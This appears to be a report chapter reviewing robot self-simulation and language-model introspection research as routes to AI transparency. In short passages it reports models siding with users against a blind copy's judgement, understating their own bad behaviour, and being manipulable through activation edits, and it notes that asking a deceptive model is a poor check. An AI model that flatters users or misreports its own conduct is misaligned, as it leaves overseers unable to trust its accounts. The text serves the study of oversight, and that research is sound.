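The roboticist Alan Winfield, who chaired the group that drafted the IEEE transparency standard, has worked for years on robots that carry a simulation of themselves and their surroundings. He calls the mechanism a consequence engine. In *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018) tested it on small wheeled robots.

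1. The engine receives the current position and direction of the robot and of the other robots near it.
2. For each action the robot could take next, the engine simulates roughly the next ten seconds. The simulation includes the walls, the other robots and a copy of the robot's own control program.
3. It marks an action as dangerous if another robot would come within 22 centimetres at any point.
4. It gives each action a value, and the robot normally takes the action with the highest one.

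The value of each action is its score for progress towards the goal, minus a penalty if the action is dangerous. A typical penalty is 100 times the best progress score available. Suppose going straight on scores 10, veering left 7 and waiting 2, and the simulation predicts a near miss if the robot goes straight on. The value of going straight on drops to 10 − 1,000 = −990, so the robot veers left. It could then truthfully report that it veered because going straight on would have brought it too close to another robot.

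The engine repeats all this twice a second. Its simulator runs about 600 times faster than real time, so each half-second allows 300 simulated seconds, enough to try 30 actions for ten seconds each.

In the main experiment, a robot had to travel two metres along a corridor while five others wandered at random. The five had only simple obstacle avoidance and represented people looking at their phones. For comparison, the researchers also had the robot head straight for the far end without the engine, swerving only when its sensors detected something a few centimetres away. They ran each version 54 times with real robots and 88 times entirely in simulation.

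| | Without the engine | With the engine |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time with another robot within 22 cm (real robots) | 25.2% | 2.0% |
| Share of time with another robot within 22 cm (simulated robots) | 22.3% | 0.3% |
| Average distance travelled (real robots) | 1.93 m | 2.65 m |
| Average time taken (real robots) | 19.6 s | 31.6 s |

The engine clearly made the robot safer. Winfield's own summary, Robohub's *Simulation-based internal models for safer robots* (2018), reports that the danger fell to zero with a relatively small increase in time and distance. This overstates the result a little, since the real robots still spent 2% of their time too close to another robot and took 61% longer to arrive. The conditions were also favourable. A motion capture system gave the robot the exact positions of all the others, and a separate computer ran the simulations. The engine also had a copy of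 the program that controlled the other robots, whereas people in a hospital corridor would be much harder to predict.

The robots also ran hand-written code, so the experiment did not involve a neural network whose choices needed explaining. It is still good evidence that a robot can act on simulations of itself.

### Answering "why did you just do that?"

A care robot is likely to have at least a rough model of the elderly person it looks after, but that person may have no idea how the robot works, or a mistaken one. In *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, Winfield (2018) later suggested that the robot could explain itself by keeping its simulations instead of discarding them, and putting them into words.

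If she asked why it had just turned left, the robot would rerun its most recent actions in simulation and might answer that it turned to avoid bumping into her. If she asked what it would do if she fell down, it would simulate its actions from a scene with her on the floor and describe what it predicted it would do. IEEE 7001 requires robots to answer both kinds of question at its higher transparency levels for users.

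A robot's answer about what it would do if its user fell can only be as good as its simulation of the fall. Suppose the robot simulates her lying in the middle of the room and tells her it would call for help. If she then falls behind the sofa, where its camera cannot see her, it may do nothing.

Another of Winfield's experiments shows that an explanation can be faithful to a robot's reasoning even when that reasoning is mistaken. Two robots, each with a consequence engine, had to pass each other. In one run out of five, both turned into the other's path, as people sometimes do on pavements, because each had predicted that the other would keep going straight. Either robot could have correctly given that prediction as its reason for turning. That explanation would be very useful to an investigator because it identifies the error, but a user might take it as a reliable account of what the other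 robot was doing.

The robot's explanation also depends on when it runs the simulation. Winfield's group built a robot that stepped in when it predicted that another robot was heading for danger. It reconsidered its options about once a second, and when two robots were in danger at once, it switched from one to the other in three trials out of five. If a robot like this reran its simulation after somebody asked for a reason, the robots' positions would have changed slightly, and the simulation might favour an action it had not taken. Storing the original simulation would avoid this problem. Winfield and Blackmore (2022) say in *Experiments in artificial culture* that the simulation engine's design makes it possible to replay and view any episode it has simulated.

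Winfield presented the question-answering robot as a thought experiment, and robots that would tell each other stories from their simulations were still in preparation in 2022. In the RoboTIPS research project, he was responsible for developing both an "explainer" system and the ethical black box. The black box seems to have got further. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft standard for it. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a staged accident with a wearable robot, in which volunteer investigators worked out the cause from interviews and the black box's data. The project's list of *publications and useful links* runs to 2025, and none of the titles mentions a test of a robot that explains itself by simulation.

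### Replaying a prediction after an accident

*Introducing RISK* (Wallbridge and Zhang, 2022) describes Rapid Internal Simulation of Knowledge (RISK), a system designed more directly for robots that use machine learning. The robot projects the output of a learned system into a hypothetical future version of its surroundings and records the result. After an accident, people can replay the recording and compare what the robot predicted with what happened.

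Wallbridge and Zhang give three principles for the design. The simulations must run fast enough for the robot to act in time. They must run on board as part of the robot's regular operation, without much outside computing power, unlike the simulators that programmers use to test code before installing it. People without expert knowledge must also be able to replay and understand the simulations.

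In one example, a person is writing at a table with a can of cola near her arm, and a robot is close enough to take the can away. The robot receives a simplified description of the scene, including the position of the can and a model of the person. It calculates whether she could accidentally knock the can over, then acts on the result. Changing the can's position or the model of the person can change whether the robot calculates that an accident is possible.

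Suppose her elbow can reach 40 centimetres and the can is 35 centimetres away. The robot leaves it there and she spills the drink. If the recorded simulation shows the can 50 centimetres away, the robot misperceived the scene. If it shows the can in the right place but her elbow reaching only 30 centimetres, the robot's model of her was wrong. If it shows the spill, the robot predicted the accident and the fault is in how it chose what to do. The first fault might require a better camera, the second a better model and the third retraining. An ordinary log of sensor readings and movements would make it harder to tell these faults apart.

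The comparison is less informative when the robot does step in. If it takes the can away, nothing spills, and nobody finds out whether she would have knocked it over. A robot that kept clearing people's tables unnecessarily could justify each removal with a recording of a simulated spill.

RISK is also at a very early stage. The publication is a two-page workshop abstract with one example, which Wallbridge and Zhang built in a standard robot simulator. The robot therefore ran a simulation inside a simulation, which they acknowledge makes its validity questionable, especially for showing that the system can run on board. They add that the scene is so simple that a robot could perhaps handle it without machine learning. They had not yet done a user study, moved the system to a real robot, tried harder scenes or generated explanations in words. There seems to be no published follow-up, so nobody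 has shown that ordinary people can understand the recordings.

### Explanations from imagined futures

Programmers had to build Winfield's simulator and the one in RISK, but a robot can also learn to simulate. A world model is a neural network that learns from experience to predict what will happen after each action. Some agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) already have a world model, because practising on predicted situations reduces how much real-world practice they need.

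In *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning through Introspective Explanations*, Wenninghoff (2024) built a prototype that turns these predictions into explanations. When a user asks about the agent's last action, the program feeds one or more past steps into the world model, which predicts the next scene. The agent's policy, the network that chooses its actions, then picks an action for that scene, and the two networks alternate until the world model predicts that the agent has reached its goal. The user sees the result as a series of pictures. For a self-driving car approaching a crossing, the series might end with the car having turned right. If it ended anywhere else, a developer would have reason to suspect that the car had learned the wrong goal.

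The pictures in the prototype were blurred and only 64 pixels square. The imagined world also did not persist, so an agent that went in a circle might not return to the same place. Wenninghoff had designed a user study but not yet carried it out.

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, did test their method on people. Their pictures show what the world should have looked like for the agent to do what the user expected, which requires running a world model backwards as well as forwards:

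Forward model: P(next state | current state, action)

Reverse model: P(current state | next state, action)

The user names the action she expected. The forward model predicts the state that action would have led to, and the reverse model works back from that state to one in which the agent would have taken the action.

Seventy people watched recordings of agents failing to make coffee in a simple game world because someone had moved, blocked or removed an object. They had to identify what had changed by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions. Those who also saw the reverse model's pictures were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for those who saw only the recordings and some still images. The group that saw the model's pictures also reported more trust in the agent and less mental effort.

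The difference is large, but the set-up made the task unusually easy for this method. Singh and colleagues trained each agent in a single unchanging environment so that it would fail when something changed. A picture of what the agent expected was therefore roughly a picture of the environment before the change, and participants could look for what had changed. An ordinary picture of the original environment might have helped just as much, but no group in the study saw one. Even with the explanations, only 27% of participants got the hardest case right, in which someone had removed an object that the agent did not need.

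The study also measured how well people understood the agents, which is not quite the same as measuring whether the pictures were faithful. Developers could check faithfulness directly by giving the policy the generated scene and seeing whether it picks the expected action.

### Training an agent to act on its own report

In *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk*, DeepMind researchers Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022) made faithfulness part of the training. They start from a problem with decoders, networks that read an agent's memory and report what it contains. A care robot's decoder might correctly report that the medicine is in the kitchen, even though this information does not affect where the robot goes. Feeding the report back to the agent as an extra input is not enough, because the agent already has the same information in its memory and can ignore the report.

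Causal Self-Talk removes that redundancy. At some points in training, the researchers replace the agent's memory with an earlier version, which in their experiments was always its state at the start of the session. The agent then has to rely on the last report it wrote before losing its memory, so it learns to put the information it needs into its reports and to act on them.

The researchers tested the method in a virtual building with five rooms. Four identical ducks stood in the outer rooms, each with a nonsense tag such as "dax" or "gavagai", and the agent had to collect the duck with a particular tag. There was a 10% chance that the tags would be shuffled between trials. Otherwise they stayed where they were, so keeping track of them helped. The agent reported which room each tag was in. The researchers used the true locations to teach it what to report, which is easy in a virtual building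 but might not be in a real home.

The researchers first checked whether the agent next went to the room that its report gave for the tag. Ordinary decoders did about as well on this test as Causal Self-Talk. Then the researchers replaced the report with one that named a random room. An ordinary decoder's report cannot affect the agent, and feeding the report back to the agent made only a tiny difference. Agents trained with Causal Self-Talk were much more likely to go to the room in the altered report. The results were weaker when the reports were sentences instead of a fixed list of tags and rooms, and one of the three versions of the training hardly worked in that case.

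This is unusually good evidence that the reports are faithful, because when the researchers changed the stated belief, the agent's behaviour changed with it. However, they had to reset the agent's memory whenever they altered a report, so the test shows that the agent acts on its report when it has little other information, but not that it would do so with its memory intact. The reports also cover only the agent's beliefs about where things are, and Roy and colleagues accept that a full answer to "why did you do that?" might include its goals and plans.

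Causal Self-Talk lets an outsider pose a hypothetical question in an unusually direct way, by changing the agent's beliefs and watching what it does. Unlike the other designs, it does not simulate the outcomes of actions.

### Was the simulated outcome the real reason?

The main weakness of explaining actions by simulating them is that a simulated outcome shows why an action was a good choice but not how a network made that choice, unless the choice was based on the simulation.

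Suppose a neural network controls a hospital robot, which stops in front of a nurse. The robot runs a simulation and explains that it would have hit her if it had kept going. This is true, but the network may have learned to stop for white coats because most of the people in its training videos wore them. In that case, the robot would have driven into a visitor in a blue coat, and nobody could have learned of this danger from the explanation.

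The designs differ in how far they avoid this problem.

| Design | When it produces the simulation or report | Effect on the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence engine | Before each action | The robot normally takes the action with the best simulated result |
| RISK | Before acting | It tests a learned system's output, and in the example decides whether the robot steps in |
| Wenninghoff's imagined futures | After the action, on request | None on the action it explains |
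| Singh and colleagues' reverse model | After the action | None on the action it explains |
| Causal Self-Talk | At every step | The report is an input to the next step |

The predicted near miss is the actual reason the corridor robot veers left. The explanation would be less complete if the robot also used a neural network. Winfield describes the engine as "a kind of governor" running alongside a controller that can work without it. If a network suggested ten actions and the engine ruled out nine, the simulations would explain why those nine were rejected but not why the network suggested those ten.

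A world model's predictions do not necessarily reveal what an agent was trying to do, even though the model influences the agent's policy during training. In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) proved that, for a common type of agent, this intention cannot in general be recovered after training. These agents choose between actions by comparing Q-values, which estimate the total future reward each action will lead to, but the total does not show what the agent expects to happen.

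For instance, suppose a delivery adds 10 points and a collision subtracts 5. One agent has learned to expect an average of 0.8 deliveries and 0.4 collisions from an action, so its Q-value is 8 − 2 = 6. Another expects 0.6 deliveries and no collisions, so its Q-value is also 6. The Q-value alone doesn't show which agent expects collisions.

Yau and colleagues therefore keep a second record during training, which they update together with the Q-values:

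Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a, x) × R(x)

Here s is the agent's situation, a is the action, and x runs over everything that might happen afterwards. R(x) is the reward for x, and H(s, a, x) is how often the agent has learned to expect x, with later events usually counting for less. The two agents have the same Q but different H.

A fresh simulation can't always replace this record. Yau and colleagues trained an agent to play blackjack using a small, fixed set of games, and it overestimated how often another card would take it over 21. As a result, it stopped taking cards too early. The record revealed this error, but a simulation with the real odds would not have.

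The record is guaranteed to match the Q-values only when the agent stores those values in a table. With neural networks, the match is approximate, though it worked well in the experiments. Even an exact match would explain only what the agent expected. Yau and colleagues say they do not try to understand the internal computations that produced a Q-value.

Simulation is better suited to questions about what a robot would do. A simulation that runs an exact copy of the robot's network can predict what the robot will do when someone falls, if the simulated fall is realistic enough. A language model usually cannot run a copy of itself, so it has to predict its own behaviour in some other way. Engineers can also use the robot's copy to investigate why it acts as it does, by changing the nurse's coat from white to blue and seeing whether the robot still stops. This test would expose the fault without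 anyone having to interpret the network, but only if someone thought to try a different coat.

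## Can a language model predict and report its own behaviour?

Language models can predict and report their own behaviour to a limited extent. With training, a model can predict simple features of its own answers better than another model that has seen the same examples. It can also report, with moderate accuracy, how much weight it gives to different considerations. It is much less clear whether models do this by examining themselves, and several experiments that seemed to show that they do have simpler explanations.

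Predicting behaviour and reporting its causes are separate abilities. Suppose a bank asks a language model whether it would refuse a certain loan applicant, and why. The bank can check the prediction by giving the model the application. The stated reason is harder to check, and a model that correctly predicts a refusal may still be wrong about what would cause it.

### Can a model predict its own answers?

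In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models how they would respond to hypothetical prompts. For example, they asked what the second character of a model's response to the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount" would be. A model that would continue with "Fuji" should answer "u". The researchers also asked whether a response would be an odd or even number, or whether it would favour gaining wealth. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning first. The researchers then gave the same model the prompt in a separate conversation to see how it responded.

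Language models that had not been trained on examples of their own behaviour predicted it about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time. After this training, it was right 49.4% of the time on sets of prompts that the training had not included.

GPT-4o might have improved just by learning patterns in its own answers that any observer could learn. To test whether it has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an outside observer with the same inputs and behavioural data lacks, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on GPT-4o's answers and compared the two models.

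| Model whose answers they predicted | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour less accurately than Llama did, despite being the more capable model, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain the gap. A lack of data doesn't explain it either, since GPT-4o's accuracy hardly improved after the first 10,000 examples.

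In another test, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but did not retrain it to predict its own answers. Its predictions then matched its new answers more often (35.4%) than its old ones (21.7%), which suggests that they were not based only on what it had learned about itself earlier.

### Self-simulation and its limits

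Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. In the example, earlier layers of the network would work out that the response is "Fuji", and later layers would pick out the second letter. This resembles the robot that tries out a movement before making it, but nobody built the model's simulator, and it leaves no recording to inspect. Binder and colleagues did not look inside the networks to confirm this hypothesis.

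The models' failures fit the hypothesis. They did no better than the simple guess at predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character, or the length of a response. A model cannot easily work out a whole review internally before it writes the first word. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, which can solve fairly long maths problems without writing out the steps, might predict more of their own behaviour, but solving a problem is a different task from predicting one's own answer to it.

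The advantage also disappeared when Binder and colleagues tested a behaviour that overseers care about, which is changing an answer under pressure, for instance when a user asks "Are you sure?" Llama, trained to predict whether it would do this, was right 74.5% of the time. GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, was right 76.5% of the time. The training did not consistently improve results on broader tests of self-knowledge either.

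### Self-knowledge or family resemblance?

A model might predict its own behaviour better than another model can just because the two models are different. A person can often guess an identical twin's choices better than a stranger could, without any access to the twin's thoughts. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raise this objection to Binder and colleagues' result and design a test that controls for similarity between models.

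They used grammar because a model's preference between two sentences can be measured directly. A language model assigns a probability to any sentence, so the direct measure is:

D = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

If a model assigns "the keys are here" 100 times the probability of "the keys is here", D is the natural log of 100, or about 4.6. The researchers also asked the model which sentence was better English. M compares the probabilities it gave to the answers "1" and "2". If a model can access what it has itself learned about grammar, its M should match its own D more closely than it matches the D of a near-identical model, such as one with the same design trained from different random starting weights.

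Song and colleagues tested 21 open models and found that a model's stated preferences predicted a closely related model's probabilities about as well as its own. The correlation between a model's stated preferences and its own probabilities never exceeded .25. A second experiment, in which models chose the better next word, gave the same result. The models were good at judging grammar, so they evidently understood the questions.

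This does not refute Binder and colleagues, because their models improved only after training and Song and colleagues trained none. Song and colleagues also accept that larger commercial models might do better. But they used a better control, and it shows that a model can answer a question about grammar correctly without using the probabilities that determine what it writes.

### What should count as introspection?

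*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter definition of introspection in response to Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan, who would count any accurate report of an internal state as introspection if the state helped to cause the report. Song and colleagues object that this would include someone who wakes up, reads a thermometer that a nurse has just used on them, and announces that they have a fever.

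Under one definition, a model introspects only if it learns about its internal state by a process more reliable than any that a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less. Researchers tested whether four language models could do this for temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Each model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered high when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and low when it asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and no better than chance at either.

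Under their definition, the experiment with the second letter does not show privileged access if the third party can run Llama. That person can simply have Llama continue the sentence, which is more reliable than asking it to predict the continuation and takes about as much computation. Song and colleagues still cite the experiment as evidence of privileged access, so they presumably have in mind a third party who cannot run the model. An auditor often can, and would then gain little from the model's predictions. The predictions would be more useful where a trial is dangerous or expensive. For example, asking an AI agent what it would do with access to a bank's payment system would be better than granting access to find out, provided the answer was reliable.

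### Letting a model ask a copy of itself

A model can also find out what it would do by asking a copy of itself. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) studied what a model would have decided if it had not known someone's race or gender, a question that matters for discrimination.

They wrote 65 scenarios in which somebody must decide whether to approve a loan, give a promotion or the like. Each came in eight versions, covering two genders and four racial groups, plus one that mentioned neither. They gave the scenarios to GPT-4.1 and a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and measured each response as:

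response = log(P(yes) / P(no))

The version that omits race and gender shows the model's decision without that information. The table gives the average distance from this blind response under different instructions.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would decide if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
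| Consider only a redacted version, given in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

These are large distances. If a model would be evenly split when blind, a shift of 1.34 towards yes raises the probability of yes to 79%, and a shift of 5.46 raises it above 99%. The instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups, but both models were furthest from their blind decisions when the researchers asked them directly to predict those decisions.

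The researchers then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. The models used it in at most 35% of cases under any instruction, and their queries often revealed the person's gender through a pronoun. To see what the method could achieve, the researchers supplied a correctly redacted query and the copy's reply, which both models mostly adopted. Their responses were then closer to the blind ones than with any other instruction, and no longer significantly favoured any group.

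A model that queries a copy of itself to predict its own behaviour is literally running a simulation, but this does not involve privileged access, because an auditor could send the copy the same query. This helps oversight, since the query and reply are in plain language and anyone can check what information the copy had and repeat the test. The method depends on good redaction, because a job application that omits the applicant's gender can still reveal it by mentioning a women's college.

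A model can also overrule its copy. In a second set of scenarios, users described a dispute and asked the models to take a side. The copies received the same dispute with no indication of which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 followed its copy 83% of the time when the copy favoured the user and 76% when it did not. Qwen showed a similar gap. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly favouring the user. That may be too strong, because the record of the exchange does not show why a model overruled its copy. The bias towards the user that affected the model's original answer could also have affected how it treated the copy's reply, without the model representing the bias at all.

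### Can a model report what drives its choices?

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, went beyond predicting answers and tested whether models could describe how they made decisions. They taught GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people, each with their own kind of decision. "Macbeth", for instance, chose between flats. Every option had five attributes, and each person chose the option with the higher total:

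total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅

Each x is the option's value on one attribute, and each w is the weight the person gives that attribute. Suppose only two attributes differ, and Macbeth gives a weight of 80 to natural light and −40 to ceiling height. A flat that scores 0.9 for light and 0.8 for height gets 72 − 32 = 40. A flat that scores 0.5 for light and 0.1 for height gets 40 − 4 = 36, so Macbeth chooses the first flat.

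The researchers picked the weights at random, so common sense was not enough to guess them. The models saw 50 choices by each person but never the weights. The models then made new choices, and the researchers used these to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they were weighting each attribute.

| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
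|---|---|---|
| Models that had not learned the preferences | .10 | −.01 |
| Models that had learned them | .54 | .50 |
| The same models after practice at reporting | .74 | .75 |

A correlation of .54 means that the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the actual weights. That is far better than guessing, but an individual report could still be badly wrong. Practice brought the models close to the best known result for people, about .80. It also helped with preferences that the researchers had not taught, raising the correlation for new kinds of choice from .46 to .71 for GPT-4o and from .40 to .70 for GPT-4o-mini.

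Plunkett and colleagues say they did not test whether the models were introspecting. Learning to choose like Macbeth might also have taught the models to describe Macbeth's tastes, in which case they could repeat the description without examining how they choose. The researchers also did not compare the models' reports with those of an outsider who had seen the same choices, so the study does not show whether the models had privileged access.

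The reports also describe a model's choices in general, so they would not tell a refused applicant whether debt decided her case.

### Training models to explain their own computations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used interpretability tools to find facts about a network, then trained a model to state them. One task dealt with hints that models follow without mentioning them. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions, ran the model with and without it, and trained a copy of the model to say whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, what the new answer would be. They also trained a model to predict the results of activation patching, which copies activations from one run to another.

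The table shows how often different models got the whole answer right about Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

| Model giving the explanation | Removing the hint | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Hints changed the answer to about half the questions, but the untrained model predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, so training made a large difference. Binder and colleagues found no lead for the model when predicting behaviour under pressure, compared with the 25-point lead over Llama here. The tasks differ in many ways, so it is hard to say why the results differ.

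Li and colleagues describe their results as evidence of privileged access, but one of them supports the family-resemblance objection. In that experiment, they trained several models to describe what activates particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B. A judge scored Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions of its own features at 76.2 out of 100. Llama-3-8B, an earlier model in the same family, scored 77.0, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3. Li and colleagues think a model describes these features better when its activations are similar to those of the network being explained. If so, a closely related model can have the same advantage as the model itself.

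This could still be very useful. With less than 1% of the training examples, Llama-3.1-8B reached at least 71% of its final score on every measure, so a developer could check a small number of explanations thoroughly and have the model produce the rest. However, the explaining model is a retrained copy of the model it explains, and retraining may have changed how the copy behaves. The copy also learns from the output of interpretability tools, so it may learn their mistakes. Li and colleagues say that in high-stakes cases people must always check such explanations with more rigorous methods.

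*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tang and colleagues showed a model can report an internal signal accurately by relying on something else that tends to occur with it. For example, a lending model might report that it is uncertain whenever an application is long. The report would be correct when the long application is also one the model is uncertain about, but wrong when the application is long and simple. Training on cases where researchers had changed the signal itself reduced this problem.

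### Can a model notice a change to its activations?

The most direct way to test whether a report depends on an internal state is to change the state and see whether the report changes. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models, using a method called concept injection. To find a pattern for "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activations after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activations after similar requests about other words. In a separate prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought, asked whether it detected one, and added the pattern to its activations while it answered.

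The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and correctly named the injected concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, they never reported one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words. Lindsey also checked whether the injections simply made the model say yes, and found that they did not increase its yes answers to unrelated questions.

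The model still failed in most trials. In one, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model denied detecting anything but added that "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed". Even when it succeeded, the model may have made up the rest of its description, such as what the injection felt like.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the irrelevant word "bread" into Claude's response and asked Claude about it. Claude said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into Claude's earlier activations, Claude accepted the word as intended. Claude's report therefore did depend on its internal state. This is a concern for accountability, because someone who could alter that state could make Claude claim responsibility for words it had not chosen.

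### Two conditions for introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that a test of introspection must meet two conditions. It must require privileged access, so that nobody could pass it using only the model's input. It must also require second-order computation, meaning that the model represents something about its own internal states, such as "my answer was a guess", rather than merely using those states.

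The second condition is needed because everything a language model does uses its internal states. When it judges that a review is positive, it relies on activations that represent sentiment, but we wouldn't call that introspection. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the total size of the activations passed a threshold. The program might be very accurate without monitoring anything in the relevant sense.

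Some earlier experiments do not meet even the first condition. Ji-An and colleagues showed that models could learn to predict labels derived from their own activations as they processed short moral statements. Singh and colleagues found that these labels largely tracked the statements' meaning. When they derived new labels unrelated to the meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

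In another experiment, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues asked models to predict how strongly they would hold on to a known fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, when a prompt contradicted it. The models chose the correct one of three categories 42% to 54% of the time. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier that was given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", without the prompt or the model's later activations. It was correct 50% to 57% of the time.

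Concept injection meets the first condition, since the input stays the same and only the activations change. Singh and colleagues doubt that it meets the second, because a model might detect only that something is odd. To test this, they added trials in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had otherwise behaved much like Claude, often reported these prompts as injected thoughts. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third possible answer, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart.

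Singh and colleagues could not run their test on Lindsey's Claude models, which may be better at this. Lindsey found that Claude could copy out a sentence correctly while also naming a concept injected at the same point, so it does not always confuse an injected concept with text. But that is a different task, and Lindsey accepts that the experiments give only indirect evidence of second-order representations. Because of the objection, Claude's 20% success rate at detecting injections is no longer good evidence that it has these representations, though it may still have them.

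### How easy is it to find the change?

Rubin and colleagues tested how hard it is to detect an injection. Their model read nine numbered sentences while they altered its activations during one of them, and then had to say which one. A random guess would be right 11.1% of the time. They also trained a probe on the model's activations to answer the same question, and repeated the test on versions of the open model OLMo 3 32B saved at different stages of its training.

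| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Early (8.4 billion tokens of text) | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The information was in the activations long before the model could report it. The probe scored 37.2% even on an untrained network with random weights. An injection evidently leaves a trace so obvious that a model could find it without any general ability to inspect its own workings. The model's success also depended on where the researchers made the injection. When they used the same strength at a slightly later layer, the finished model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7%.

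A model can contain information about itself that it does not report, and its reports may come from a different source than its behaviour. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that models trained as assistants continue their own text with more confidence than text by another model, so they recognise it in some sense. These models can also report when somebody else has written part of their response, but they do so by a different mechanism. A correct report about who wrote a passage therefore does not reveal the process that made the model more confident.

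### Which results concern behaviour, and which concern causes?

The table sorts the experiments by what a positive result would tell an overseer.

| Experiment | Predicting behaviour | Reporting causes |
|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | Yes, for short answers | No |
| Song and colleagues, on grammar | Yes, for preferences between sentences or words | No |
| Christian and Mazor | Yes, for decisions without certain facts | Partly, by showing whether those facts mattered |
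| Plunkett and colleagues | Indirectly | Yes, for average weights over many choices |
| Li and colleagues | Yes, for answers without a hint | Yes, for the effect of a hint or an activation |
| Lindsey, Singh and colleagues and Rubin and colleagues | No | Only for changes that researchers made |

When a model predicts how it would respond to an altered input, the prediction can also help explain its behaviour. If it correctly predicts that it would have given a different answer without a hint, it has identified the hint as a cause of its answer. Models that had not been trained to make such predictions were very bad at it in the two studies that tested this directly. Qwen3-8B rarely recognised that a hint had affected its answer, and GPT-4.1 misjudged its own decisions most when asked to imagine not knowing an applicant's race and gender. Training largely solved the problem for hints, but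 nobody has shown that it would work for every influence on a decision.

An overseer who can rerun the model with altered input should therefore do so, and use the model's own account mainly to decide which inputs to alter. If a lending model reports giving weight to an applicant's district, it is worth changing the district and rerunning the model, even if the report turns out to be wrong. Rerunning the model does not help when nobody knows what to change, or when the cause is a goal the model acquired in training rather than its input. Self-reports would be most valuable in those cases, but these experiments provide the least evidence about them. They used preferences between flats, answers to quiz questions and patterns that researchers had put in the models, because someone already knew the right answers.

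## Could simulation-based introspection satisfy the transparency requirements?

Simulation-based introspection could satisfy some of the transparency requirements, mostly where someone can check its answers. A robot that acts on its own simulations can give a true reason for rejecting an action. A language model can describe its decisions in words anyone can understand, but it is often wrong about what would have changed them, and it tends to understate its bad behaviour.

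### Five tests

The laws, standards and safety rules differ a good deal, but to satisfy them, a system that explains itself would essentially have to pass five tests.

1. The person affected can understand the explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the CJEU ruled that handing over a complex formula is not enough.
2. The explanation is true of the procedure "actually applied", as the same ruling requires.
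3. A human overseer can use it before the system acts. The AI Act expects overseers to be able to interpret an output and override it.
4. Investigators can use it after an accident, which is what the logs in IEEE 7001 are for.
5. It remains reliable when the system might gain by misreporting. No rule puts it quite this way, but California makes developers report certain kinds of deception by their models, and asking a deceptive model is a poor way to find out about them.

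The table shows how three methods do on these tests. The first is simulation, as in Winfield's robots. The second is self-prediction, in which a language model says directly what it would do, or what would have changed its decision. The third is querying a copy, in which the model or an auditor gives the altered case to a fresh copy of the model.

| Test | Robot simulation | Model self-prediction | Querying a copy |
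|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligible to the person affected | Probably, since people can watch a replay, but few studies have checked | Yes, the answer is in ordinary language | Yes, the query and the reply are both in ordinary language |
| True of the procedure actually applied | Yes if the robot chose its action by the simulation, no if a separate network chose it | Often not, and a reader can't tell which answers are wrong | Yes about what the altered case produces, but silent about how the model got there |
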